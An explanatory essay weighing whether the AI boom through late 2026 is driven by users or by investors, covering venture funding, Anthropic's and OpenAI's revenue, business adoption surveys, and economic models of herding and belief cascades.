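# Is the AI boom driven by investors or by users?

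## What the question asks and how the boom unfolded

The AI boom is the surge of investment and product launches that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares, pays for start-ups and much of the AI laboratories' work. Large technology companies pay for most of the data centers and chips, using their own profits and, increasingly, borrowed money. American venture investors put $515.8 billion into companies in the first nine months of 2026, 82.7% of it into AI companies, according to NVCA (2026), the industry's trade body. The total was about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year.

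Whether customers or investors set this pace is disputed. In *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, Ma (2026) reviewed the events since 2022 that Wall Street had taken for the end of the boom, from heavy borrowing by cloud companies to an admission by OpenAI's chief executive that an AI bubble exists. Each time, earnings kept rising and share prices recovered to new highs. This record fits either view, since traders who buy again after every scare may be responding to real demand or may be taking part in a bubble. In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, Albergotti (2026) argued that money will not be what derails AI.

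There are four possible explanations for the AI boom. Customers may want the products, and investors may be responding to that demand. Investors may be copying one another. Technology companies may have needed a new source of growth after their slump in 2022. Or investors may be making a reasonable bet on future demand. More than one of these can be true, partly because "driven by" has more than one meaning.

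### What "driven by" can mean

A cause could explain why a boom happened at all, how large it became, or which companies got the money. For example, ChatGPT's popularity may explain very well why investors turned to AI but poorly why they spent hundreds of billions of dollars instead of a tenth as much.

Because a few deals make up most of the total, the size of the boom has to be explained separately from investors' choice of companies. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint report by the trade body NVCA and the data company PitchBook, found that half of the money in American venture deals in 2025 went into 0.05% of them, or about eight of roughly 16,000. The same report found that five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Deals under $100 million, which are nearly all deals, brought in only an eighth of the money in the first half of that year. Copying could therefore be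 rampant among ordinary venture funds and still barely affect the total. Explaining the total requires explaining a handful of enormous investments in companies such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

Two thought experiments help separate the influence of users from that of capital. In the first, ChatGPT spreads just as fast as it did, but interest rates are high and investors have little to spend. If AI companies would still have grown about as large on their customers' payments, investors' enthusiasm did not determine the size of the boom. In the second, capital is as plentiful as it really was, but most people try the chatbot once and drop it. If investors would have put large sums into AI anyway, users did not cause the boom.

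Nobody can run either experiment, but recent history offers rough approximations. Venture funding set its previous record in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The mid-2026 report from PitchBook-NVCA (2026) attributes the high valuations of 2021 to low interest rates and abundant money, and those of 2026 mainly to AI. So cheap capital can produce a funding boom without chatbot users, though in 2021 it did not produce an AI boom. In 2023 the conditions were nearly reversed. ChatGPT had spread widely, but capital had become scarce, and American venture funding fell to less than half its 2021 level. The growth in users was evidently not enough to raise total funding within a year, although one year is a short trial and the total may hide a shift toward AI.

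The shares of the boom due to users and to investors need not add up to 100%. If the boom would have been a fifth of its actual size without the users, and also a fifth without the plentiful capital, then each cause accounts for four-fifths of it. The two also reinforce each other, because investors' money pays for free chatbots, which attract users, and the number of users attracts more investors.

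### How a venture fund works

A venture fund gets its money from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, which supply capital but do not pick the investments. A management firm picks them. It charges a yearly fee, commonly about 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of any profit, commonly about 20%. On a $1 billion fund, a 2% fee is $20 million a year, regardless of how the start-ups perform.

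Start-ups raise money in rounds, typically a year or two apart. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, explain that investors fund companies in stages so they can stop when the news is bad. But this also makes each company dependent on investors in later rounds. If they hold back, a sound company can go bankrupt even though its product and prospects have not changed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk.

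In their example, a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of paying $4. If it fails, another $1 buys one last attempt at the same odds. Counting both attempts, the project has an expected profit of $1.50. Adding the first investor's $1 makes the company worth $2.50, so that investor gets 40% of it. If the first attempt fails, a new investor gets 50% for the second dollar, and the first investor's share shrinks from 40% to 20%. The first investor's expected payoff is 0.5 × $4 × 40% plus 0.25 × $4 × 20%, which equals the $1 invested.

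Without the second investor, the odds of the first attempt are the same, but the first investor's 40% has an expected payoff of only 80 cents. To break even, that investor must demand half the company, which lowers the company's value, including the invested dollar, from $2.50 to $2. This is a small example of the case where users stay the same and capital becomes scarcer. A fifth of the company's value depended on a belief about what other investors would do later.

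In the full model, the damage is greatest for the most novel ventures, because giving them all their money at the start would remove the investor's option to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that very new technologies may need a hot market, a period in which unusually many start-ups get funded, to get through their early years. On this view, a high failure rate among companies funded in a boom does not prove that investors chose badly, since bolder experiments fail more often and pay more when they succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf take the swings between hot and cold markets as given, without explaining them, and model how rational investors respond.

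Investors in a start-up get their cash back when a larger company buys it or when it lists its shares on a stock exchange. In a listing, the company can sell new shares while existing holders sell some of their own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing in November 2026, provides for both kinds of sale, and the company receives nothing from the holders' sales. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic's offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, was the largest ever.

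Most funds are still waiting for such a day. Only 18 American venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, by NVCA's count, while 992 private companies worth at least $1 billion each had a combined value of $5.7 trillion on paper. Those paper values call for some caution. PitchBook-NVCA points out that the valuation announced after a round reflects the highest price anyone paid in it, and that the round may include money committed earlier, as was the case for $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026.

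### Revenue, annualized revenue and profit

Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period, and profit is what remains after costs. AI companies often announce annualized revenue, or run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026). The two figures are compatible because sales were growing quickly. A run rate of $47 billion means $3.9 billion a month, while the average month in that half-year brought in $2.7 billion.

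Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 to get the run rate also magnifies accidental spending. Willison cites an anonymously sourced story of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That month's spending would add $6 billion to the run rate.

Companies also differ in what they count as revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this difference explains why news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September 2026 and at $50 billion in October. The higher figure was an estimate using Anthropic's method, made for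 investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

Profit is harder still to pin down. Nolan took four different results for the same six months from Anthropic's prospectus:

| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result | How it treats the main items |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion | Includes a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million | Leaves out that charge, includes staff pay in shares |
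| Adjusted result | Profit of $1.6 billion | Also leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts |
| Cash from operations | Inflow of $3.9 billion | Counts only cash received and paid |

Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss, though it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses that charge and calls the company profitable. He is right to dismiss the charge, but pay in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, who are left owning a smaller part of the company. The small operating loss is therefore the fairer measure, and by that measure customers very nearly covered the costs of those six months. They have yet to cover the computing power that Anthropic has promised to buy, which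 Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

### What a growing income is worth

Investors pay for income that a company has not yet earned, and a standard formula links the two:

price = income / (r − g)

Here income is next year's profit available to the owners, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate of that income. The formula adds up the income from all future years, after increasing each year's income for growth at rate g and discounting it at rate r because investors have to wait for it. With r at 9% and g at 5%, the difference is 4%, and the price is 25 times income.

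Small changes in r or g can move the price a lot. If investors expect growth of 7% instead of 5%, the price doubles to 50 times income. If the required return rises from 9% to 10%, perhaps because government bonds pay more, the price falls by one fifth, to 20 times income, even with the same customers and expected growth. Scarcer capital lowers prices by raising r, while fewer users lower them by reducing income and g. Investors can only guess at g, and they can easily adopt someone else's guess.

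The formula works only when g is below r and stays constant forever. For a company whose sales multiply every year, an analyst has to forecast the fast years one by one and apply the formula to the slower years that follow. The formula still gives a sense of scale. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At 25 times income, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $70 billion that keeps growing at 5% to justify that price, and it was roughly breaking even in the first half of 2026.

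In a bubble, prices or investment are well above what later earnings can repay. This doesn't depend on investors' motives, so a bubble can form even when every investor does careful research, and investors who copy one another may turn out to be right. A fall in prices doesn't prove there was a bubble, because a rise in the discount rate, r, can lower prices by itself. Only later earnings can show whether a boom was a bubble, so people in the middle of one can disagree in good faith.

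### How the boom unfolded

Venture funding in the United States reached its earlier peak in 2021, when interest rates were near zero and young companies could easily go public or find a buyer. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly to fight inflation. Technology shares fell, and companies that had hired freely began to lay off staff. The slump gave them reason to look for a new source of growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this slump, on November 30, 2022.

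Microsoft made a large new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google and Meta rushed to release competing products. Total venture funding kept falling that year and began to recover in 2024, while the cloud companies built more and more data centers. Early in 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about whether so much spending was necessary, but the spending continued. By the third quarter, nearly half of the world's venture funding was going to AI companies, according to Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025).

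American venture funding in the first half of 2026 exceeded that of any earlier full year. The rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic listed in November. By then borrowing was becoming more expensive, because war in Iran and high oil prices had pushed up bond yields and the Federal Reserve was raising rates again. In October investors turned against CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI. In late November the main American share indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). AI shares fell sharply again on December 4.

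## The case that users and customers are driving the boom

People who credit users with the boom think investors are following customers. They argue that ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier technology, that companies pay large sums for AI, and that suppliers cannot build data centers fast enough to meet demand. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that "frontier AI is becoming part of everyday life for people around the world." The usage figures support that claim well, but they are much weaker evidence that demand caused the investment, because a lot of the money was invested before the revenue arrived.

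### How many people use AI

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. It reached 900 million in late February 2026, and OpenAI later passed a billion active users, less than four years after the chatbot's launch, CTV News reported. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's monthly count is a looser measure than OpenAI's weekly one because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Many people are presumably counted in both.

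ChatGPT gained users at record speed partly because it had become so easy to try a new website. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and took about six years to reach a billion monthly users, but only a little over a billion people were online in 2006, compared with about five billion when ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT also required no new device and was useful even to people whose friends had not joined.

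ChatGPT's growth has slowed since 2025. It gained nearly 50 million weekly users a month between March and October of that year, and about 20 million a month from then until late February 2026. The Information reported on July 28, 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number. The September total would mean that growth suddenly sped up, unless it also counts people who use only OpenAI's other products. Gemini grew quickly over the same period, so ChatGPT's growth probably slowed more because of competition than because people lost interest in chatbots.

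### What people use AI for and who pays

In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Searching for information was the most common use, at 35.1% of respondents, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Respondents also mentioned coming up with ideas (22.9%), work (20.9%) and school projects (11.7%). Only 4.5% said that someone had used AI instead of hiring a person.

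Those answers may explain why so many people use chatbots without paying. Web search, the nearest substitute for the most common use, is free. A person who replaces a hired tutor or designer with AI might spend some of the savings on it, but few households had made that switch. But the survey is almost a year and a half old, and AI models can now do far more paid work than they could then.

OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers when it had more than 900 million weekly users, so roughly 6% of users were paying. The user count shows that the other 94% were interested in a free product, but not how many of them would stay if OpenAI charged them.

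Free use can still support a large business if somebody else pays. Google's search engine is free, and "Google Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI is also trying advertising. Its trial reached annualized revenue of $100 million in under six weeks, or about 11 cents a year per weekly user. The trial reached only some users, so this figure understates what advertising could earn, but advertising revenue was still far from covering the cost of OpenAI's free users.

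Businesses make up a larger share of revenue than of customers. They accounted for over 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the time of the same announcement, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of 2026. At Anthropic, about 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year supplied 74% of revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, or roughly $230 each.

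### How many businesses use AI

The best-known official figures on business use of AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It covers about 1.2 million American businesses with employees, divided into six groups. The bureau surveys a different group every two weeks, so it can publish new results that often while sending each business the questionnaire only once every 12 weeks. According to a National Academies description of the survey, about 10% of businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026. That was still about 117,000 respondents, but a large sample does not prevent bias if AI users are more or less likely than others to respond.

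The bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services." Tabarrok (2026) noted in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then asked about AI use "in any of its business functions," which includes simple office tasks such as drafting emails. The measured share jumped to over 17%.

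Healthcare's reported AI use has kept rising under the broader survey question, from 17.3% in the first survey to 24.6% in the one covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Census data compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. That rise of about seven percentage points in under a year is real growth in reported use. But comparing the 3.7% reported under the earlier wording with 24.6% counts the effect of the new wording as adoption.

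The second change followed an executive order from President Trump. Since October 19, 2026, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that the government formerly called this artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name had little visible effect on the share answering yes. The share of businesses that say they do not know whether they use the technology has risen to 13.9%, but nobody has established that the new name is the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

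Businesses have adopted AI at least as fast as they planned to. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, the share using it was above that range. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans made at the beginning of 2025 had proved accurate by the end of June that year.

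Large companies use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 23.3% for those with one to four. Use also varies by industry. In May it was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and media, and about 14% in retail.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses three results from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, the Real-Time Population Survey found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's business survey put adoption at about 78%. The Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 employees. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees, so if an executive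 at the bank reports any use of AI, all 40,000 employees count toward its figure.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census results with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software.

| Survey or data | Who it covers | What counts as use | Result |
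|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0%, to November 1, 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI for their own job | About 41%, end of 2025 |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 US businesses in its payment records | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69%, published in 2026 |
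| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by employees | Any use at the firm | About 78%, end of 2025 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

Ramp's figure is the most useful for judging willingness to pay because it is based on payments rather than survey answers. But it covers only businesses in Ramp's records. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, generalized it to "more than half of all businesses," which that sample cannot support.

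These percentages don't measure how much businesses use AI or spend on it, since a firm with one $20 subscription counts as an adopter. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Revenue can therefore grow quickly after adoption levels off, or stay low even when adoption is widespread. Suppliers' financial accounts are a better guide to how much customers want AI at the prices they pay.

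### What customers have paid

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report summarized in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The amended listing prospectus, covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), adds figures through September 2026.

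| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| October to December 2025 | About $2.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

(The figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting the other periods from longer totals.)

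According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of this revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes. A company can pay for subscriptions to software that its employees never open, but it pays for tokens only when a person or program uses the model. Anthropic's sales therefore track actual use more closely than most software revenue does, though they do not show whether the use was worth the money to the customer.

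Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth fell from 144% to 47%. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars shrank too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and contract discounts took away about $600 million, less than half of the difference. A shortage of computing power may explain some of the rest by limiting how much Anthropic could sell.

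Anthropic may also not want to keep earning some of its revenue. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reported. For the first nine months, that share would be roughly $2 billion. These customers paid for the product, so they count as demand, but investors can't rely on that demand.

OpenAI has not published full accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times its revenue a year earlier. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from the two companies counting sales through cloud providers differently. Under either method, customers were paying the two companies several times as much as a year before.

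### OpenAI's stall in late 2026

OpenAI then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, or growth of about a quarter in two months. Missing such an ambitious target would not be alarming by itself, but the lack of any growth is more surprising because OpenAI had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

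OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified. It told Forlini that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. But the third quarter ended in September, before the reported stall, so the reply doesn't show what happened in October and November.

OpenAI's rivals should have stalled in the same months if businesses in general had stopped wanting more AI, and gained what OpenAI lost if customers were switching. There is some evidence of switching. People inside OpenAI blamed the stall on the disappointing reception of its new model, GPT-6.2, and one early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming. Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service where developers buy access to many companies' models.

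The dates only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the model's reception cannot explain what happened in October. Neon appeared in late November, too late to have taken much revenue by the end of the month. OpenAI's customers are more likely to have moved to Anthropic, but Anthropic's published accounts stop in September. Insiders also told the *Journal* that existing customers had not increased their spending, which could be because they were giving extra work to a rival or because they had all the AI they wanted.

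Switching seems the better explanation, because Anthropic and Google were both still growing quickly in their latest reported quarters. But two months of data from one company are too little to rule out a wider slowdown. A third possibility is that customers used more AI while competition pushed down the price. In that case demand would be healthy, but suppliers' revenue could still disappoint their investors.

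If customers switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, it would mean that demand for AI was holding up while investors had paid too much for one supplier. That distinction matters a great deal to the question of what drives the boom, though it is little comfort to an investor in OpenAI.

### Shortages of computing power

Anthropic's third quarter also provides the clearest evidence that supply has fallen behind demand, because the company paid a premium to get more computing power at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on this capacity, which according to its prospectus costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The company gave that expense as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without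 which it would have made an operating profit.

Sales at Google's cloud division also suggest that customers are driving the boom. Sales rose 103% in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, while operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, Xinhua reported. Operating income went from about 24% of sales to 36%. A supplier with many idle machines would probably have to cut its prices, which would tend to shrink its margin. Traffic through the interface that lets other companies' software use Google's models rose 40% in three months.

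However, Google's cloud sales partly overlap with Anthropic's growth as evidence of demand. Anthropic is a Google customer and has promised to spend about $121.3 billion there, according to Rijo. When Anthropic uses investors' money to rent Google's machines, Google records the payment as customer revenue. Adding Google's growth to Anthropic's would therefore count some demand twice and some investment as demand.

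AI companies also need computing power to develop new models, even when sales are flat, so competition to train better models can create a shortage without any extra customers. The high price of short-notice capacity shows that buyers badly wanted more machines, but not how much of that need came from serving customers and how much from research that investors were paying for.

### Whether demand came before the investment

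The timing weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which investors respond to sales. In the third quarter of 2025, when AI companies were already receiving nearly half of the world's venture funding, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, a twelfth of what it would be a year later. Investors who bought shares then could not have been reacting to the sales of 2026.

Investors could have been reacting to users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and very few products had ever attracted so many people. But almost all of them used it for free, so investors had to base the amount they invested on forecasts of how many would eventually pay and how much business customers would spend.

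Revenue was much higher by 2026, but investment had grown too. American AI companies raised about $427 billion from venture investors in the first nine months of the year, according to the industry totals given earlier. Over the same months, Anthropic, the largest seller of AI models, took in $33.2 billion from customers. Customers' payments could therefore have covered only a small part of the expansion. This gap does not prove that investors went too far, because a young industry normally invests more than it earns.

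The two leading companies differ sharply in how much investors subsidize their users. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, or $1.03 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to Landymore, and revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue. Some of that spending went into research on future models, not into serving free users.

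If new investment had stopped in mid-2026, Anthropic could probably have kept serving its customers at about the same prices, although it could not have paid for all the computing power it had promised to buy. OpenAI would have had to charge more, limit free use or cut its research once its cash ran out. Anthropic is therefore the best example of a business that customers could sustain by themselves, but it reached that point only after investors had covered years of losses.

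Customers may also be buying AI because other customers are. Brown points out that a company that decides it is behind in adopting AI "starts spending to catch up." Published adoption rates can give a company that impression. A manager who sees that nearly 90% of organizations use AI may buy AI tools without a clear purpose, and that purchase then counts toward the next survey's adoption rate and a supplier's revenue. Nobody has measured how common this is. Where it happens, revenue overstates how many customers have found a use for AI on their own.

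## The case that investors are copying one another

Investors who bought into AI companies before the revenue arrived had to guess how many free users would ever pay, which gave them good reason to watch what other investors did. Economists call it herding when people invest because others have, and put little weight on their own information. If enough investors do this, money can keep going to AI companies with little new evidence about customers.

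Even careful, calm people may copy one another, either to protect their reputations or because other people's choices seem to be better evidence than their own impressions. Both motives plausibly influence venture capitalists, but the evidence that they have made the AI boom much larger is weak. Most of the figures cited as evidence would look the same if investors had each reacted independently to the same good news.

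### Copying to protect a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore valuable information of their own. Society loses that information, but the choice makes sense for the manager. Because skilled people tend to notice the same things while unskilled people make mistakes at random, outsiders can attribute a mistake shared by several managers to bad luck that would have misled anyone.

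An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which half. Each manager gets a signal about a project, such as an impression from meeting the founders. All skilled managers get the same signal, which is right three times in four. An unskilled manager's signal is a coin toss. Outsiders see who invested and how the project turned out, and they assume that each manager acted on his or her own signal.

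Two skilled managers share a single signal, which is good one time in four if the project is bad. Two unskilled managers also both get a good signal one time in four, because each has an independent 50% chance of getting one. Both pairs are equally likely to invest and fail together, so outsiders who see this still give each manager a 50% chance of being skilled. But if one manager invests and fails while the other stays out, they cannot both be skilled, since skilled managers would have agreed. The chance that the one who failed is skilled drops to one in six.

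Now suppose the first manager has invested and the second has a bad signal. Outsiders will judge the second manager as follows:

| Second manager's choice | Chance of being skilled, if the project succeeds | Chance of being skilled, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 64% | 50% |
| Stays out | 17% | 50% |

Investing is never worse for the second manager's reputation than staying out and may be much better, so a manager who cares only about reputation will ignore the bad signal. Staying out earns no extra credit even if it proves right, because the disagreement suggests that at least one of the two managers is unskilled. Outsiders may eventually realize that the second manager always follows the first. They then learn nothing from the second manager's decision, and their estimate of the chance that this manager is skilled stays at 50%, which is still at least as high as it could be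 if the manager stayed out.

In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in some degenerate cases, herding can occur in the paper's model even if skilled managers do not get similar signals. Managers also improve their reputations by being right, and the first manager's choice is evidence about what is right.

Venture investors have reputations to protect because they must persuade limited partners to back a new fund every few years. Two managers of small funds described this pressure in an interview in the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* by Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026). Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures said limited partners want to know whether a firm will be in the very small group that gets into the best deals. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures said limited partners "are chasing where capital is already going" because they expect the highest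 returns there, and called fear of missing out a weakness in this market. Both compete with bigger funds by being different, so they have an interest in saying that everyone else copies one another.

Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them from managers who "ride the herd" to prove their quality. A fund that buys a tiny stake in a famous AI company at a very high price may be riding the herd. The stake may earn little, but it lets the fund tell its limited partners that it can get into deals many investors want.

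### How a belief cascade forms

Investors who care only about profit can end up copying one another too. In a belief cascade, people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew. At some point each new person rationally ignores their own information and follows the others.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor has a private signal about it that is right two times in three. A good signal is twice as likely when the project is good as when it is bad, so it doubles the odds that the project is good. A bad signal halves those odds.

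The first investor gets a good signal and buys, at odds of 2 to 1. The second also gets a good signal and buys, at 4 to 1. The third gets a bad signal. Having seen two purchases, this investor starts from 4 to 1, halves the odds, and still sees 2 to 1 in favor, so the third investor buys. The fourth knows that the third would have bought with either signal and learns nothing from that purchase. The fourth therefore also starts from 4 to 1 and buys regardless, as does everyone afterward. (This assumes that an investor who sees even odds follows his or her own signal.)

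If the project is bad, the first two signals will both be wrong 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, or 1 time in 9. If they conflict, the third investor is left at even odds and the process starts again. Two signals are four times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong, so with enough investors, one bad project in five ends with everybody buying. A lone investor would do worse, buying a bad project one time in three. But a hundred investors who pooled their signals and followed the majority would make that mistake less than one time in a thousand.

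A thousand purchases in a cascade thus contain no more information than the first two, which makes cascades fragile. If someone publishes a negative report that is only as reliable as one private signal, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next investor with a bad signal then faces even odds and stays out.

In this example the price stays the same however many people buy. Rising prices make cascades harder to sustain. If a good project pays $1 and a bad one pays nothing, the project is worth 80 cents after two purchases. A seller who understands this will charge 80 cents. The third investor's bad signal makes the project worth only 67 cents to them. They will refuse to buy, and everyone can learn from the refusal.

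Romano's *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* describes conditions under which investors can herd even when prices adjust, including transaction costs, traders who care about their reputations, and uncertainty about several things at once. All of these are common in venture capital. In addition, start-up share prices change only when a company raises money or someone sells shares privately, and an investor who doubts a start-up usually has no way to bet against it.

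### Why a cascade can end in a crash

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) uses a belief cascade to explain the dot-com boom and crash. The belief was in Get Big Fast, the strategy of spending heavily to win market share before making a profit. In the paper's model, the boom ends badly because outside investors see much less than the venture capitalists they fund.

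In the model, an opportunity may suit a large investment, a small one or no venture investment at all. Each venture capitalist gets a noisy private signal about an opportunity and then makes a large bet, makes a small bet or buys safe bonds. A bet pays off only if its size fits the opportunity. Venture capitalists see the size of one another's bets but not one another's signals, and they learn the results after a delay. Outside investors wait longer for results and see only whether a venture capitalist backed a start-up, not the size of the bet.

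If the first few bets happen to be large, later venture capitalists conclude that large bets are usually right and make them regardless of their own signals. In Goldfarb and colleagues' numerical example, everyone initially thinks that half of all opportunities suit large bets, and this cascade begins after five large bets in a row. Venture capitalists then put too much money into ventures that need little and some money into ventures that deserve none, so total spending rises.

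Limited liability makes large bets more tempting, because venture capitalists share in the profits but bear none of the losses. A $100 bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying $800 returns $80 on average, a loss of $20. A venture capitalist who keeps 20% of any profit still expects to earn $14 from it, while the outside investors expect to lose $34. Real funds usually set losses against profits across the whole fund before paying the manager, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

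The cascade breaks once venture capitalists learn that early large bets have failed, and a single failure can be enough. They switch to small bets, which succeed in the example. If outside investors could see the switch, the boom would end in a correction, with money moving from large ventures to small ones. But they can see only that venture capitalists are still backing start-ups, which people with nothing to lose might do anyway. They discover the early failures while the venture capitalists are already changing course. After seeing four failures, outside investors withdraw all their money, just when venture capitalists have learned to invest it well. They return three periods later, after seeing the first small bet succeed.

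The dot-com figures resemble this pattern. The average internet deal almost quadrupled in size between early 1996 and the summer of 2000. Commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. However, the model can generate many different histories, and Goldfarb and colleagues focused on those that looked like the real one, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model. They also doubt that limited partners are as poorly informed as the model assumes, since most are sophisticated institutions. They think the assumption is more realistic for people who buy shares when a start-up goes public.

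Limited partners have not rushed into the AI boom. American venture firms raised $67 billion for new funds in 2025, the lowest amount in nine years, while venture deals reached $320 billion (NVCA, 2026). If the boom ends as it does in the model, the withdrawal is more likely to begin in the stock market.

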